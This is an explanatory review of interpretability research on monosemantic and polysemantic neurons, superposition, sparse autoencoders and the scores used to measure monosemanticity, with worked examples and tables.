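# Recovering monosemantic features without sparsity constraints

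## What a monosemantic neuron is and why networks rarely have them

A monosemantic neuron is a unit in a neural network that responds to only one concept, such as water in pictures. If every neuron were monosemantic, a person could tell what the network had detected in an input by looking at which neurons were active. Most neurons in large networks are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, so a high activation does not show which one is present. This is a central obstacle for interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained network's outputs by what happens inside it.

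The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes another network's activations and rebuilds them from a large set of units, only a few of which may be active at a time. Many of these units respond to a single concept even when the original neurons do not.

The limit on active units is a sparsity constraint. Whether monosemantic features need one is an open question, because researchers have proposed other mechanisms that might also produce them: statistical independence, activity that cannot fall below zero, training on pairs of similar and dissimilar inputs, separate groups of neurons for separate classes, and changes to the network's architecture. Neurons become polysemantic for more than one reason, and which of these mechanisms can succeed depends on the reason.

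### Neurons, features and directions

A network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants and usually applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's output, and its activation is its value for a given input. A layer with d neurons therefore maps each input to a point in a d-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron.

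A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this image shows water". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study on which much later theory builds, treats each feature as a direction in activation space. If two features have directions W₁ and W₂ and are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. Each axis of the space corresponds to one neuron, so a feature whose direction lies along an axis is carried by a single neuron, while one whose direction points between axes is carried by several together.

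This picture is a hypothesis. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others, since some concepts occupy curved or many-dimensional structures. The word "feature" is also hard to define. Elhage and colleagues provisionally defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, and admitted that this is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues start from the concept, which they define as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, whether or not humans have a word for it.

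The best-known polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Zoom In* that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting a property that cats and cars share, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image to make the neuron's activation as high as possible. The resulting images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations,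 English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Neuroscientists call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes. Their famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is an example, since it also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). The two actresses could count as two concepts or as one, "the cast of *Friends*", so any measure of how polysemantic a network is depends on how concepts are divided. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a version of this problem in language, where a neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks may be tracking one word form with two senses.

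A measurement on the language model GPT-2 has a similar weakness. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) takes the 30 per cent of neurons with the highest activations for each class in a dataset and reports how much these sets overlap. For the two classes of IMDB film reviews, positive and negative, the overlap exceeds 60 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent expected for two random sets of the same size. But both classes are about films, so a perfectly monosemantic "film" neuron would be in both sets.

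### Enough room, but the wrong axes

A layer with at least as many neurons as features could represent each feature with its own neuron. Whether it does depends on whether training favours the neuron axes over other directions, and often it doesn't.

Two neurons can represent the concepts water and grass as (1, 0) and (0, 1), which makes each neuron monosemantic. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees makes each neuron's activation depend on both concepts.

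| The image shows | Original activations | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| water only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| grass only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| both | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both neurons now mix the two concepts. The first is positive for water, negative for grass, and zero when both or neither are present. The second is active when water or grass is present.

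Yet the layer as a whole has lost no information. Water and grass are still at right angles, and every code has the same length as before. In general, a rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, so rotation preserves the similarity between any two activation vectors h and k: (Rh)·(Rk) = h·k. Reconstructions also stay the same if the next layer, which multiplies h by a matrix V, uses VRᵀ instead, because VRᵀRh = Vh. An objective that depends only on similarities or only on reconstructions therefore has the same value for the original layer, the rotated one, and every rotation in between. Because of this rotation symmetry, a solution whose features align with individual neurons would be a coincidence.

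Elhage and colleagues point out that if you apply any invertible matrix M to a set of word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model gives the same outputs although the coordinates have all changed. They say that such a space has no privileged basis. The residual stream of a transformer, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, is another example. In these spaces it makes little sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable.

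A function that acts on each coordinate separately breaks the symmetry. ReLU leaves (0, 1) unchanged but turns the rotated grass code (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), so the two versions no longer behave alike. A layer with such a function has a privileged basis, which encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) traces both axis-alignment and "grandmother neurons", units that stand for one specific thing, to functions of this kind. This evidence suggests that monosemantic neurons result from design choices rather than from deep learning itself, which is encouraging for efforts to obtain them without sparsity.

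Features are identifiable under a training objective if every optimal solution recovers the same ones, up to the order of the neurons and the scale of each. If z is the vector of true feature values and h(z) is the vector of activations, every optimum must have the form h(z) = DPz, where P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders, and D is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, which only rescales. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves this for non-negative activations, under further assumptions about the data and the energy of the code. In the water-and-grass example, the features are not identifiable, because h(z) = Rz is as good as h(z) = z but does not have the form DPz. More data or longer training would not help, because the two solutions score the same on any data.

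Identifiability alone does not make an axis meaningful. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, usually yields a unique set of axes. But Elhage and colleagues note that for two correlated features a and b, the leading component is (a + b)/√2, which is the mixed second neuron in the table. *Objective-Specific Privileged Bases via Full-Prefix Matryoshka Learning* (2026) therefore aims for axes that are unique and also match the structure of the training objective.

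Sometimes there are no correct axes to find. For example, north and east coordinates describe a position on an open plain just as well as north-east and south-east coordinates do. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) warns that axis-alignment can become ill-defined for symmetric data like this. Approximate symmetries are also a problem. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) examines whether independent training runs assign features to the same neurons, and finds that approximate symmetries and symmetries in the data still play a significant role after the exact symmetries are gone.

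A layer can become polysemantic by accident even when it has a privileged basis and at least as many neurons as features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. The random starting weights can place several features close to the same neuron, and training then leaves them there. Encouraging sparsity is the standard remedy for polysemanticity, but regularisation that does so can help preserve this arrangement.

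### More features than dimensions

When a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis, just as three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network stores these features along overlapping directions. This is possible because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the dimension, so a high-dimensional space has room for far more of them than exactly perpendicular ones. The overlap causes interference, so an input that contains one feature looks slightly as if it contained others.

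Elhage and colleagues showed when a network will pay that price. Their toy model squeezes n feature values x through m < n dimensions and tries to restore them:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is. With two features and one dimension, the network can represent the first feature and lose the second, W = [1, 0], or store the two in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. In the second case, if only the first feature is present, with value x, then h = x, the output before ReLU is (x, −x), and ReLU gives the correct answer, (x, 0). The same holds for the second feature. This method fails only when both features are present, because they cancel.

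Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is present, so that both are present with probability p², and give both features equal importance. With b = 0, the expected error is p/3 for the network that drops a feature and p²/3 for the network that superposes them. At p = 0.1, the error with superposition is a tenth as large. At p = 1 the errors are equal, and a suitable constant b makes the dedicated dimension better. A network without the ReLU never gains from superposition, because interference then always adds error.

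The same logic applies to five features in two dimensions, where the arrangement depends on how often the features are absent. When all features are always present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and does not store the rest. When each is absent 80 per cent of the time, it stores four, as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it stores all five as a pentagon. In the small cases that Elhage and colleagues mapped in detail, the network switches abruptly from one strategy to another, which they call a phase change.

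The hidden layer in these first experiments had no privileged basis, so the results concern directions rather than neurons. Elhage and colleagues then applied a ReLU to the hidden layer as well. With ten features and five neurons, all the neurons were monosemantic as long as features were present at least half the time. When features were present between 20 and 50 per cent of the time, the three most important kept their own neurons and the next three shared the remaining two. At 4 per cent or below, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. A network trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons also became less monosemantic as features became rarer. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for some minor ones, so they appeared monosemantic at their strongest activations and polysemantic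 at weaker ones.

Rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, and language has many of them. Elhage and colleagues also note that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. This is consistent with their account but does not establish it. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and observe that dictionary methods such as SAEs can recover interpretable features even without superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, finding polysemantic neurons does not prove what causes them. Showing that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions requires recovering that many features with a stated decoder.

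Removing superposition is not enough to make neurons monosemantic either. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, the strictest possible sparsity constraint. This rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with a network that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word from four equally likely, mutually exclusive features A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain a quarter of the time and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. This result depends on cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. Under squared error, the two options can do equally well, or the monosemantic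 one can do better.

### Three demands that people run together

"Monosemantic" can mean that each neuron responds to only one concept, that each concept has only one neuron, or that changing a neuron changes only that concept in the model's behaviour. A network can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

If three neurons in a layer respond only to water, anyone reading their activations will interpret each one correctly, but the network will still recognise water when one of them is switched off. The one-neuron network of Bricken and colleagues has the opposite problem, because features A and B share its only neuron. SAEs can have the first problem on a large scale, with one concept spread across many units. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Prakash and colleagues on the language model Gemma2-2B-Instruct, in which changing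 whether the model refuses requests meant disabling 2,538 SAE units, while "backup" units became active as others went silent.

The requirement about behaviour is the hardest to meet. In the rotated example, adding 1 to the second neuron adds 0.71 of water and 0.71 of grass. Superposition has the same effect on directions as rotation has on neurons. Ivanov and colleagues write that features that share dimensions cannot change independently, and they connect this with the side effects researchers see when they steer a model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and intervening on it affects the model's behaviour for both. Their definition excludes a neuron that responds to water and grass but affects the model's behaviour only for water, which most authors would call polysemantic.

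Another shift in usage appears in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025), which explicitly uses "more monosemantic" to mean "with less superposition". By that standard the rotated code for water and grass is perfectly monosemantic, because its two directions do not overlap, even though neither neuron has a single meaning.

It is also doubtful that every concept should have its own neuron. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions only to save space from features that share them because they are related. For example, the days of the week may form a circle in activation space, with Monday between Sunday and Tuesday, and giving each day its own neuron would lose that order.

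### Finding features and building them in

The two broad ways to obtain monosemantic features are to recover them from a trained network's activations, as SAEs do, and to train a network whose own neurons are monosemantic. Olah and colleagues named both approaches in 2020, and Barez and colleagues call the second "interpretability by design."

Recovery doesn't affect the network's performance, because it doesn't change the network. But nobody knows in advance how many features there are, and the recovered neurons are "virtual" ones that aren't part of the network itself. If there is superposition, recovery also needs a further assumption, because it means inferring many numbers from fewer. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colours in a plane. Let red be (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2) and blue (−½, −√3/2). These vectors add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three doesn't move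 the point. A dark red with one third red and no green or blue therefore lands on the same point as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. The point alone doesn't determine the colour, but if at most two of the three are ever present, it must be dark red. Here the assumption of sparsity makes recovery possible, and a method that doesn't use it needs another assumption instead. If there is no superposition and the neurons are merely rotated, recovery is easier, and a different assumption may well be enough.

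Training a network to be monosemantic avoids the problem of decoding an existing one, but it creates other problems. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy models by penalizing hidden activity, but this raised the loss. They expected a large increase in real models, because superposition in effect makes a network bigger. Their colleagues at Anthropic later gave up on this approach for language models, for the reason shown in the one-neuron example. Evidence for one approach does not support the other, because a training method that yields monosemantic neurons in a small image classifier does not help anyone read an existing language model, and decoding an existing model with a good dictionary leaves its neurons unchanged.

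### Three senses of sparsity

"Sparse" has at least three senses in this literature, besides the rarity of many features in the data. A sparsity constraint is a penalty or hard limit in training that keeps most units at zero for any one input, as in an SAE. Emergent sparsity is mostly-zero activity that appears without such a constraint. For example, if activations cannot be negative and a network codes two concepts that never occur together as (1, 0) and (0, 1), half of its activations are zero. Structural sparsity comes from the wiring, as in mixture-of-experts networks, which divide their neurons into groups called experts and use a router to send each input to only a few of them. One toy network that Chaudhari and colleagues trained had three experts with two neurons each and sent every input to one expert, so four of the six neurons were unused for each input.

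Whether a method can recover monosemantic features "without sparsity" may depend on what "sparsity" means. A method with no sparsity penalty can still route each class to its own neurons, which imposes much of what the penalty would have. Emergent sparsity is harder to judge because monosemanticity itself produces it. If water appears in 5 per cent of images, a neuron that responds only to water must be silent for the other 95 per cent. Mostly-zero activity is therefore expected in a monosemantic layer however the layer came about, and it cannot show that sparsity made the neurons monosemantic. To test whether it did, an experimenter has to change the sparsity and keep the rest of the method the same.

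## How monosemanticity is scored

To test whether sparsity makes neurons monosemantic, researchers need a score for how monosemantic a neuron is. Most scores are computed from the neuron's activations over a large set of inputs. Some use another neural network to judge whether two inputs show the same concept, while others use human labels or a written explanation of the neuron. The choice of score matters for methods without a sparsity constraint, because some scores rise with sparsity almost by construction.

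### Similarity between the images that activate a neuron

Pach, Karthik and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the Monosemanticity Score (MS) for image models. If a neuron responds to one concept, the images that activate it should resemble each other. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass every image through a separate, pretrained image model to get an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar images. The similarity sₙₘ of images n and m is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.
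2. Rescale the neuron's activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result ãₙ for image n.
3. Give each pair of images the weight ãₙãₘ, which is large only if both activate the neuron strongly.
4. Average the similarities with these weights, over all pairs of different images:

MS = Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ / Σ ãₙãₘ

To compare MS with human judgement, Pach and colleagues (2025 preprint) asked 71 online workers which of two sets of images was more focused on the same thing. Each set held only the 16 images that most activated a neuron. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority answer agreed with MS 82.8 per cent of the time. Agreement was 56.6 per cent, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8. The study therefore supports MS as a measure of how alike a neuron's top images look, but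 provides no evidence about weaker activations.

Pach and colleagues then scored CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and SAEs trained on its layers. In CLIP's last layer the original neurons all scored about 0.01. An SAE with the same number of units averaged 0.16, and its best unit reached 0.82. At 64 times that width the best unit scored 1.00, but the average fell to 0.13, after a peak of 0.23 at four times the width. Changing the number of units that may be active at once, K, had a clearer effect:

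| K | Mean MS | Share of variance rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

K also determines how many images each unit responds to, so this result may not be direct evidence that sparsity makes units monosemantic. The SAE had 768 units, so at K = 1 the average unit is active for about 0.13 per cent of images, close to the share of a single class in ImageNet, the 1,000-class dataset used here. At K = 50 it is active for 6.5 per cent, equivalent to 65 classes. Images from 65 classes will usually be less alike than images from one, even if the unit responds to a single broad concept.

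The gap in MS between SAE units and the original neurons is also hard to interpret. The original neurons' scores were almost identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, probably because of the rescaling in step 2. These neurons take positive and negative values, so rescaling them to between 0 and 1 puts a typical activation near the middle. Nearly every pair of images then gets a similar weight, and MS is close to the average similarity of two random images, whatever the neuron responds to.

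A single negative activation can sharply lower a neuron's MS. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 for the 1 per cent of images that show water and 0 for the rest, and that water images have similarity 0.8 to each other while all other pairs have similarity 0. Its MS is 0.8. If one image with activation −1 is added, rescaling raises every activation of 0 to 0.5, and MS drops to about 0.0003. A method whose units can have negative activations will therefore tend to score badly even if its units are as selective as those of an SAE.

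### Separation between labelled concepts

A dataset with labelled concepts lets researchers directly compare a neuron's activations for each concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) started with an overlap count like the one for GPT-2, using the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each concept. When the concepts were four parts of speech, all four sets shared about 38 per cent of their neurons in a language model and about 18 per cent in an SAE trained on it.

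The count ignores how strongly a neuron responds to each concept, so they also defined a concept-separability score. Let fᵢ be the distribution of a neuron's activations on inputs with concept i, for k concepts, and let M be the average of these distributions. With H for entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is, the score is

D = √(H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(fᵢ)) / √(log₂ k)

The score D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of a neuron's activations for different concepts, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the distributions are the same for every concept and 1 if they do not overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues set D to 1 for any neuron that is active for only one concept, and average D over all neurons in a layer. On news articles sorted by topic, the language model Gemma-2-2B scored 0.366, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 16,000 units scored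 0.650 and one with about 65,000 units scored 0.709.

A neuron can have high separability and still respond to several concepts. One with activation 0.2 for dogs, 0.4 for cars, 0.6 for food, 0.8 for buildings and 1 for water gets the top score, because the concept can always be identified from the activation value. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, and argue that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic. By the usual definition it is polysemantic, and someone who knows only that it is active learns very little about which concept is present.

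The special rule for neurons with one concept favours SAEs, since a unit that is active for only one sentence in the dataset satisfies it. The score also covers only the concepts labelled in the dataset, so a neuron that responds to both sports news and Korean text looks monosemantic if the dataset contains no Korean.

### Explanations tested on new inputs

Automated interpretation needs no labels. In the usual procedure, one language model sees inputs that strongly activate a unit and writes an explanation, such as "mentions of Socrates". A second model then uses the explanation to predict the unit's activations on inputs the first model did not see. If the predictions are accurate, the explanation has captured what the unit responds to. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces this procedure to work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI.

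The score depends heavily on which inputs the test includes. Zhang and Wang give the example of a unit that responds to Socrates and to Los Angeles, and is active on about 0.01 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words). A random sample will probably contain neither, so the explanation "Socrates" gets a perfect score by predicting that the unit is never active. Sorting activations into ten equal-width bins up to the maximum has a different weakness, because one extreme value puts nearly all the others in the lowest bin.

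Their alternative divides each unit's inputs into low, medium and high activations, draws one from each group and has the judging model rank them. A random ranking is right one time in six. They tested this on 80 synthetic features, each with a correct explanation and one that swapped the high and medium inputs. Ranking favoured the correct explanation for all 80 features. Prediction with fixed bins did so for 67, and tests of whether the unit is active did so for at most 22.

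All these procedures score a unit, an explanation and a judge together. A low score may mean that the unit is polysemantic, or that the first model wrote a poor explanation of a monosemantic unit.

### A neuron that is clean only at the top

Suppose a set of 300 images contains 60 each of water, dogs, cars, food and buildings. Two images have similarity 0.8 if they show the same concept and 0 otherwise. One neuron has activation 1 for 20 of the water images, 0.2 for the other 40, and 0 for everything else. A second neuron is identical except that it also has activation 0.2 for 40 images of each of the other four concepts.

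| Measure | Water only | Mixed weak activations |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 images that show water | 100% | 100% |
| All activating images that show water | 100% | 27% |
| MS | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Concept separability, counting zeros | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The two neurons look the same if only their top 20 images are compared. MS separates them clearly, and the second neuron's score of 0.23 is not far above 0.16, the average similarity of two random images in this set. But MS gives little weight to very weak activations. If the second neuron's weak activations were 0.05 instead of 0.2, its MS would be 0.44. Its separability would stay at 0.32, because separability depends on whether the distributions overlap, not on how strong the activations are. However, the first neuron's separability is 1.00 only because of the special rule, and one weak response to a car would lower it to about 0.55.

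The explanation "the image shows water" passes any test that compares only the second neuron's top images with images of other concepts that don't activate it. It fails when the test includes weakly activating images, because 160 of those 200 images show no water.

*MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows an SAE unit that activates most strongly for polar bears and ice, and more weakly for sports and food.

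### Hidden polysemanticity in the busiest units

A layer's average score weights all units equally, although some account for far more of the activation than others. Zhang and Wang measured each unit's dominance, which is its share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs on language models. In the median SAE, which has thousands of units, the ten most frequently active units accounted for 7.8 per cent of the activation.

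The most dominant units were also somewhat harder to explain. The judging model ranked all three inputs correctly 61.8 per cent of the time for the top quarter of units by dominance, compared with 64.1 per cent for the rest. The difference is small, but it appeared in 65 per cent of the SAEs and persisted when Zhang and Wang allowed longer explanations and swapped the language models. It was larger in SAEs that enforce a fixed number of active units, and absent in two other designs. A test that used no language model gave a consistent result. In synthetic SAEs with known concepts, the dominant units were less likely to respond to only one concept.

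Dominant units were also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang count two units as redundant if the directions they add to the rebuilt activation have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Units in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active unit. In one SAE, a unit for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose" were active together only 7 times, but separately 316 and 57 times. Yet their directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the model's activations raised the probability of the same next word. Zhang and Wang call it sharding when an SAE splits one direction among several units, each active in a different context. Each of these units can look monosemantic, so scoring units one at a time does not reveal the split.

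They also found that sparser SAEs concentrated more of their activation in a few dominant units in 17 of the 18 combinations of design and width that they tried on GPT-2. A tighter sparsity constraint may therefore suppress minor units without making the major ones cleaner.

These results are part of the Atomic Interpretable Unit framework, which proposes five criteria for a whole dictionary: each unit represents one concept, each concept has one unit, the units cover all concepts, every unit activates for some input, and few units activate for any one input. The first four follow from the aim of matching units to concepts one to one. The fifth, sparsity, is included because people cannot use an explanation with a thousand terms. On this view, a dictionary can be perfectly monosemantic without being sparse, though it would be hard to read.

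### The embedding that judges similarity

MS depends on the image model that supplies the embeddings. Pach and colleagues mainly used DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and repeated the measurements with a smaller version of CLIP. With CLIP, the original neurons averaged 0.48 instead of 0.01, and the SAE as wide as the layer averaged 0.59 instead of 0.16. A score of 0.48 is therefore excellent with DINOv2 but no better than chance with CLIP. MS values are comparable only when the embedding and the images are the same. The ordering of neurons is more robust, as human judgements agreed with the two versions about equally well, from 56 or 60 per cent for the pairs of neurons closest in score up to 100 per cent for the most distant.

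Which items count as similar also depends on the embedding. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) applies MS to products with embeddings learned from users' choices, so two items can count as similar because the same people like them. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) uses no outside embedding. It represents each image as the set of SAE units that are active for it, and compares two images by how many units they share and how many they do not. The similarity measure therefore comes from the SAE being evaluated, and duplicate units can raise the score, because two images that both activate one copy also both activate the other.

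### "Dog" or "golden retriever"

"Dog" could count as one concept, or each breed could count as its own, and every score implicitly chooses a level of granularity. Suppose two golden retrievers have similarity 0.8, two dogs of different breeds 0.5, and a dog and a fire engine 0. A neuron that responds only to dogs, and equally to ten breeds, has an MS of about 0.53. A neuron whose activating images are 85 per cent golden retrievers and 15 per cent fire engines has a higher MS, about 0.60, even though it mixes two unrelated concepts.

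Pach and colleagues report data that fit this in their preprint. They trained an SAE on photographs of living things, with units in nested groups whose sizes matched the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. Average MS rose from 0.06 in the coarsest group to 0.24 in the finest. Images of a single family are more alike than images of a kingdom, so the score would rise even if every unit were equally clean.

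Zhang and Wang respond that a claim of monosemanticity should state its granularity in advance. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try instead to derive the granularity from the representation. They write a model's activation for input x as the usual sum of feature directions A weighted by strengths z, f(x) = Az(x), and assume that at most K of the M features are present at once, with nonnegative strengths. Together, A and z work like a vocabulary of M words that describes any input in at most K words. Peng and colleagues prove that, if the inputs contain rich enough combinations of features, no other exact vocabulary has shorter descriptions, and any smaller one needs at least 2K words for some input. They define the atoms as the features of this uniquely efficient vocabulary.

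One of their examples shows why some concepts are more economical than others. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might invent a single word for the pair. To describe a tree alone, they would then need a second word for "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been better.

Under this definition, "dog" and "golden retriever" can both be atoms. Peng and colleagues prove a version of their result for such hierarchies, which predicts that a large enough SAE will have separate units for parent and child. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two text-embedding models, and the largest did contain chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns. In a 4,096-unit SAE, a unit for "transform" mixed mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest SAE had a separate unit for each. About 70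 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-unit SAE had a close match in every larger one, which supports the idea that some features are stable, but the other 30 per cent or so did not.

This definition favors sparsity, however. The atoms are the features that give short descriptions, and Peng and colleagues looked for them with SAEs. If a method without a sparsity constraint finds different features, they are wrong under the theory's assumptions.

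### Training on the score

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues turned MS into a training objective, MonoLoss. The obstacle was cost, since the formula compares every pair of images. They removed it by keeping three running totals for each neuron: u = Σãₙ, v = Σãₙ² and w = Σãₙhₙ, where hₙ is the embedding of image n scaled to length 1. Squaring the length of w multiplies every image by itself and by every other image, so

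|w|² = v + 2 Σ ãₙãₘsₙₘ

with the sum over pairs. The numerator of MS is therefore ½(|w|² − v), and by the same argument the denominator is ½(u² − v). For the mixed neuron in the water example, u = 60 and v = 28, so the denominator is 1,786. One pass through the images gives exactly the same score as comparing all pairs. For 65,536 images it took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

During training, they compute MS on each batch of images, average it over the active neurons, and add one minus this average to the usual loss. For an SAE on CLIP, mean MS rose from 0.361 to 0.514, and reconstruction quality fell by less than one percentage point. For an SAE on an image classifier, mean MS rose from 0.245 to 0.646, but reconstruction quality fell more. They also fine-tuned two image models with the extra term. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.34 to 80.93 per cent at the strongest setting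 but fell slightly at the three weaker ones, so the gain may be noise.

A network trained to raise its monosemanticity score may do so by a shortcut. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues applied MonoLoss directly to a classifier's existing last layer, the network overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, and they had to add a new layer to prevent this. A network can also raise its average score by leaving neurons inactive, because the average excludes inactive neurons. At the strongest setting for one image model, nearly 40 per cent of the SAE's units dropped to a score of zero.

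A neuron's score can also rise because it responds to fewer images. In ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared two neurons of equal rank. The one trained without MonoLoss was active for 2,837 images and the one trained with it for 73. The test set alone has 1,000 images per class, so the second neuron detects only a small part of any class. The images that activate it are very similar, but it may be a less useful concept detector than a neuron with a lower score.

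Class purity is better evidence because MonoLoss does not use class labels. It is the share of a unit's activating images that belong to the unit's most common class. Purity rose in all 12 combinations of image model and SAE design, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723. This suggests that the units became more selective, but units that activate on fewer images are often purer too, and purity also depends on how finely ImageNet divides its classes. A stricter test would use an embedding not used in training and compare units that are active equally often, alongside random baselines and interventions on the network.

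## What a sparsity constraint does

A sparsity constraint ties concepts to particular units, which reconstruction alone cannot do, and lets an SAE recover more features than a layer has dimensions. But it also distorts what the SAE finds, and some of this distortion would remain even with perfect training.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation vector h, with d numbers, into a code z with K numbers, one for each unit. K is usually several times larger than d. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of K directions, which are the columns of the dictionary D:

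z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise this loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code, which is the sum of its absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ that controls how strongly activity is penalized. Counting the active units would be a more direct measure of sparsity, but as Barez and colleagues explain, almost any small change to the code leaves the count the same, so the gradient is almost always zero and gradient descent can't use it to reduce the count.

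The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1. Without this rule, an SAE could halve every number in the code and double the length of every column. The reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty would halve, but just as many units would be active.

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small. Suppose one unit points exactly along an activation of length a, and the unit's value is z. The loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the unit's value is λ/2 below the feature's actual strength. A TopK SAE avoids this shrinkage because it trains on reconstruction error alone. Its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero.

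Other variants change how the encoder decides which units are active. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated input can use more units than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each unit and sets any value below it to zero. A gated SAE computes whether a unit is active separately from how active it is. Barez and colleagues report that JumpReLU has given the best reconstruction at equal sparsity, but such gains do not reliably improve results on practical tests.

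### How sparsity picks out axes

In the earlier example of water and grass, rotating the code by 45 degrees changes its L1 norm but not the reconstruction or the length of any vector.

| The image shows | Original code | L1 norm | Rotated code | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water only | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| grass only | (0, 1) | 1 | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| both | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

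The penalty therefore breaks the rotation symmetry, but it does not always favour the monosemantic code, because images that show both water and grass have a lower penalty after the 45-degree rotation. The original code has the lower average penalty if images with both are less than 0.71 times as common as images with only one. If water and grass are equally common and occur independently, each must appear in less than about 59 per cent of images. No angle between 0 and 45 degrees gives a lower average penalty than the better of these two codes. An L1 penalty favours axes on which the data are mostly zero, and these match the concepts only when the concepts are rare enough and do not occur together too often.

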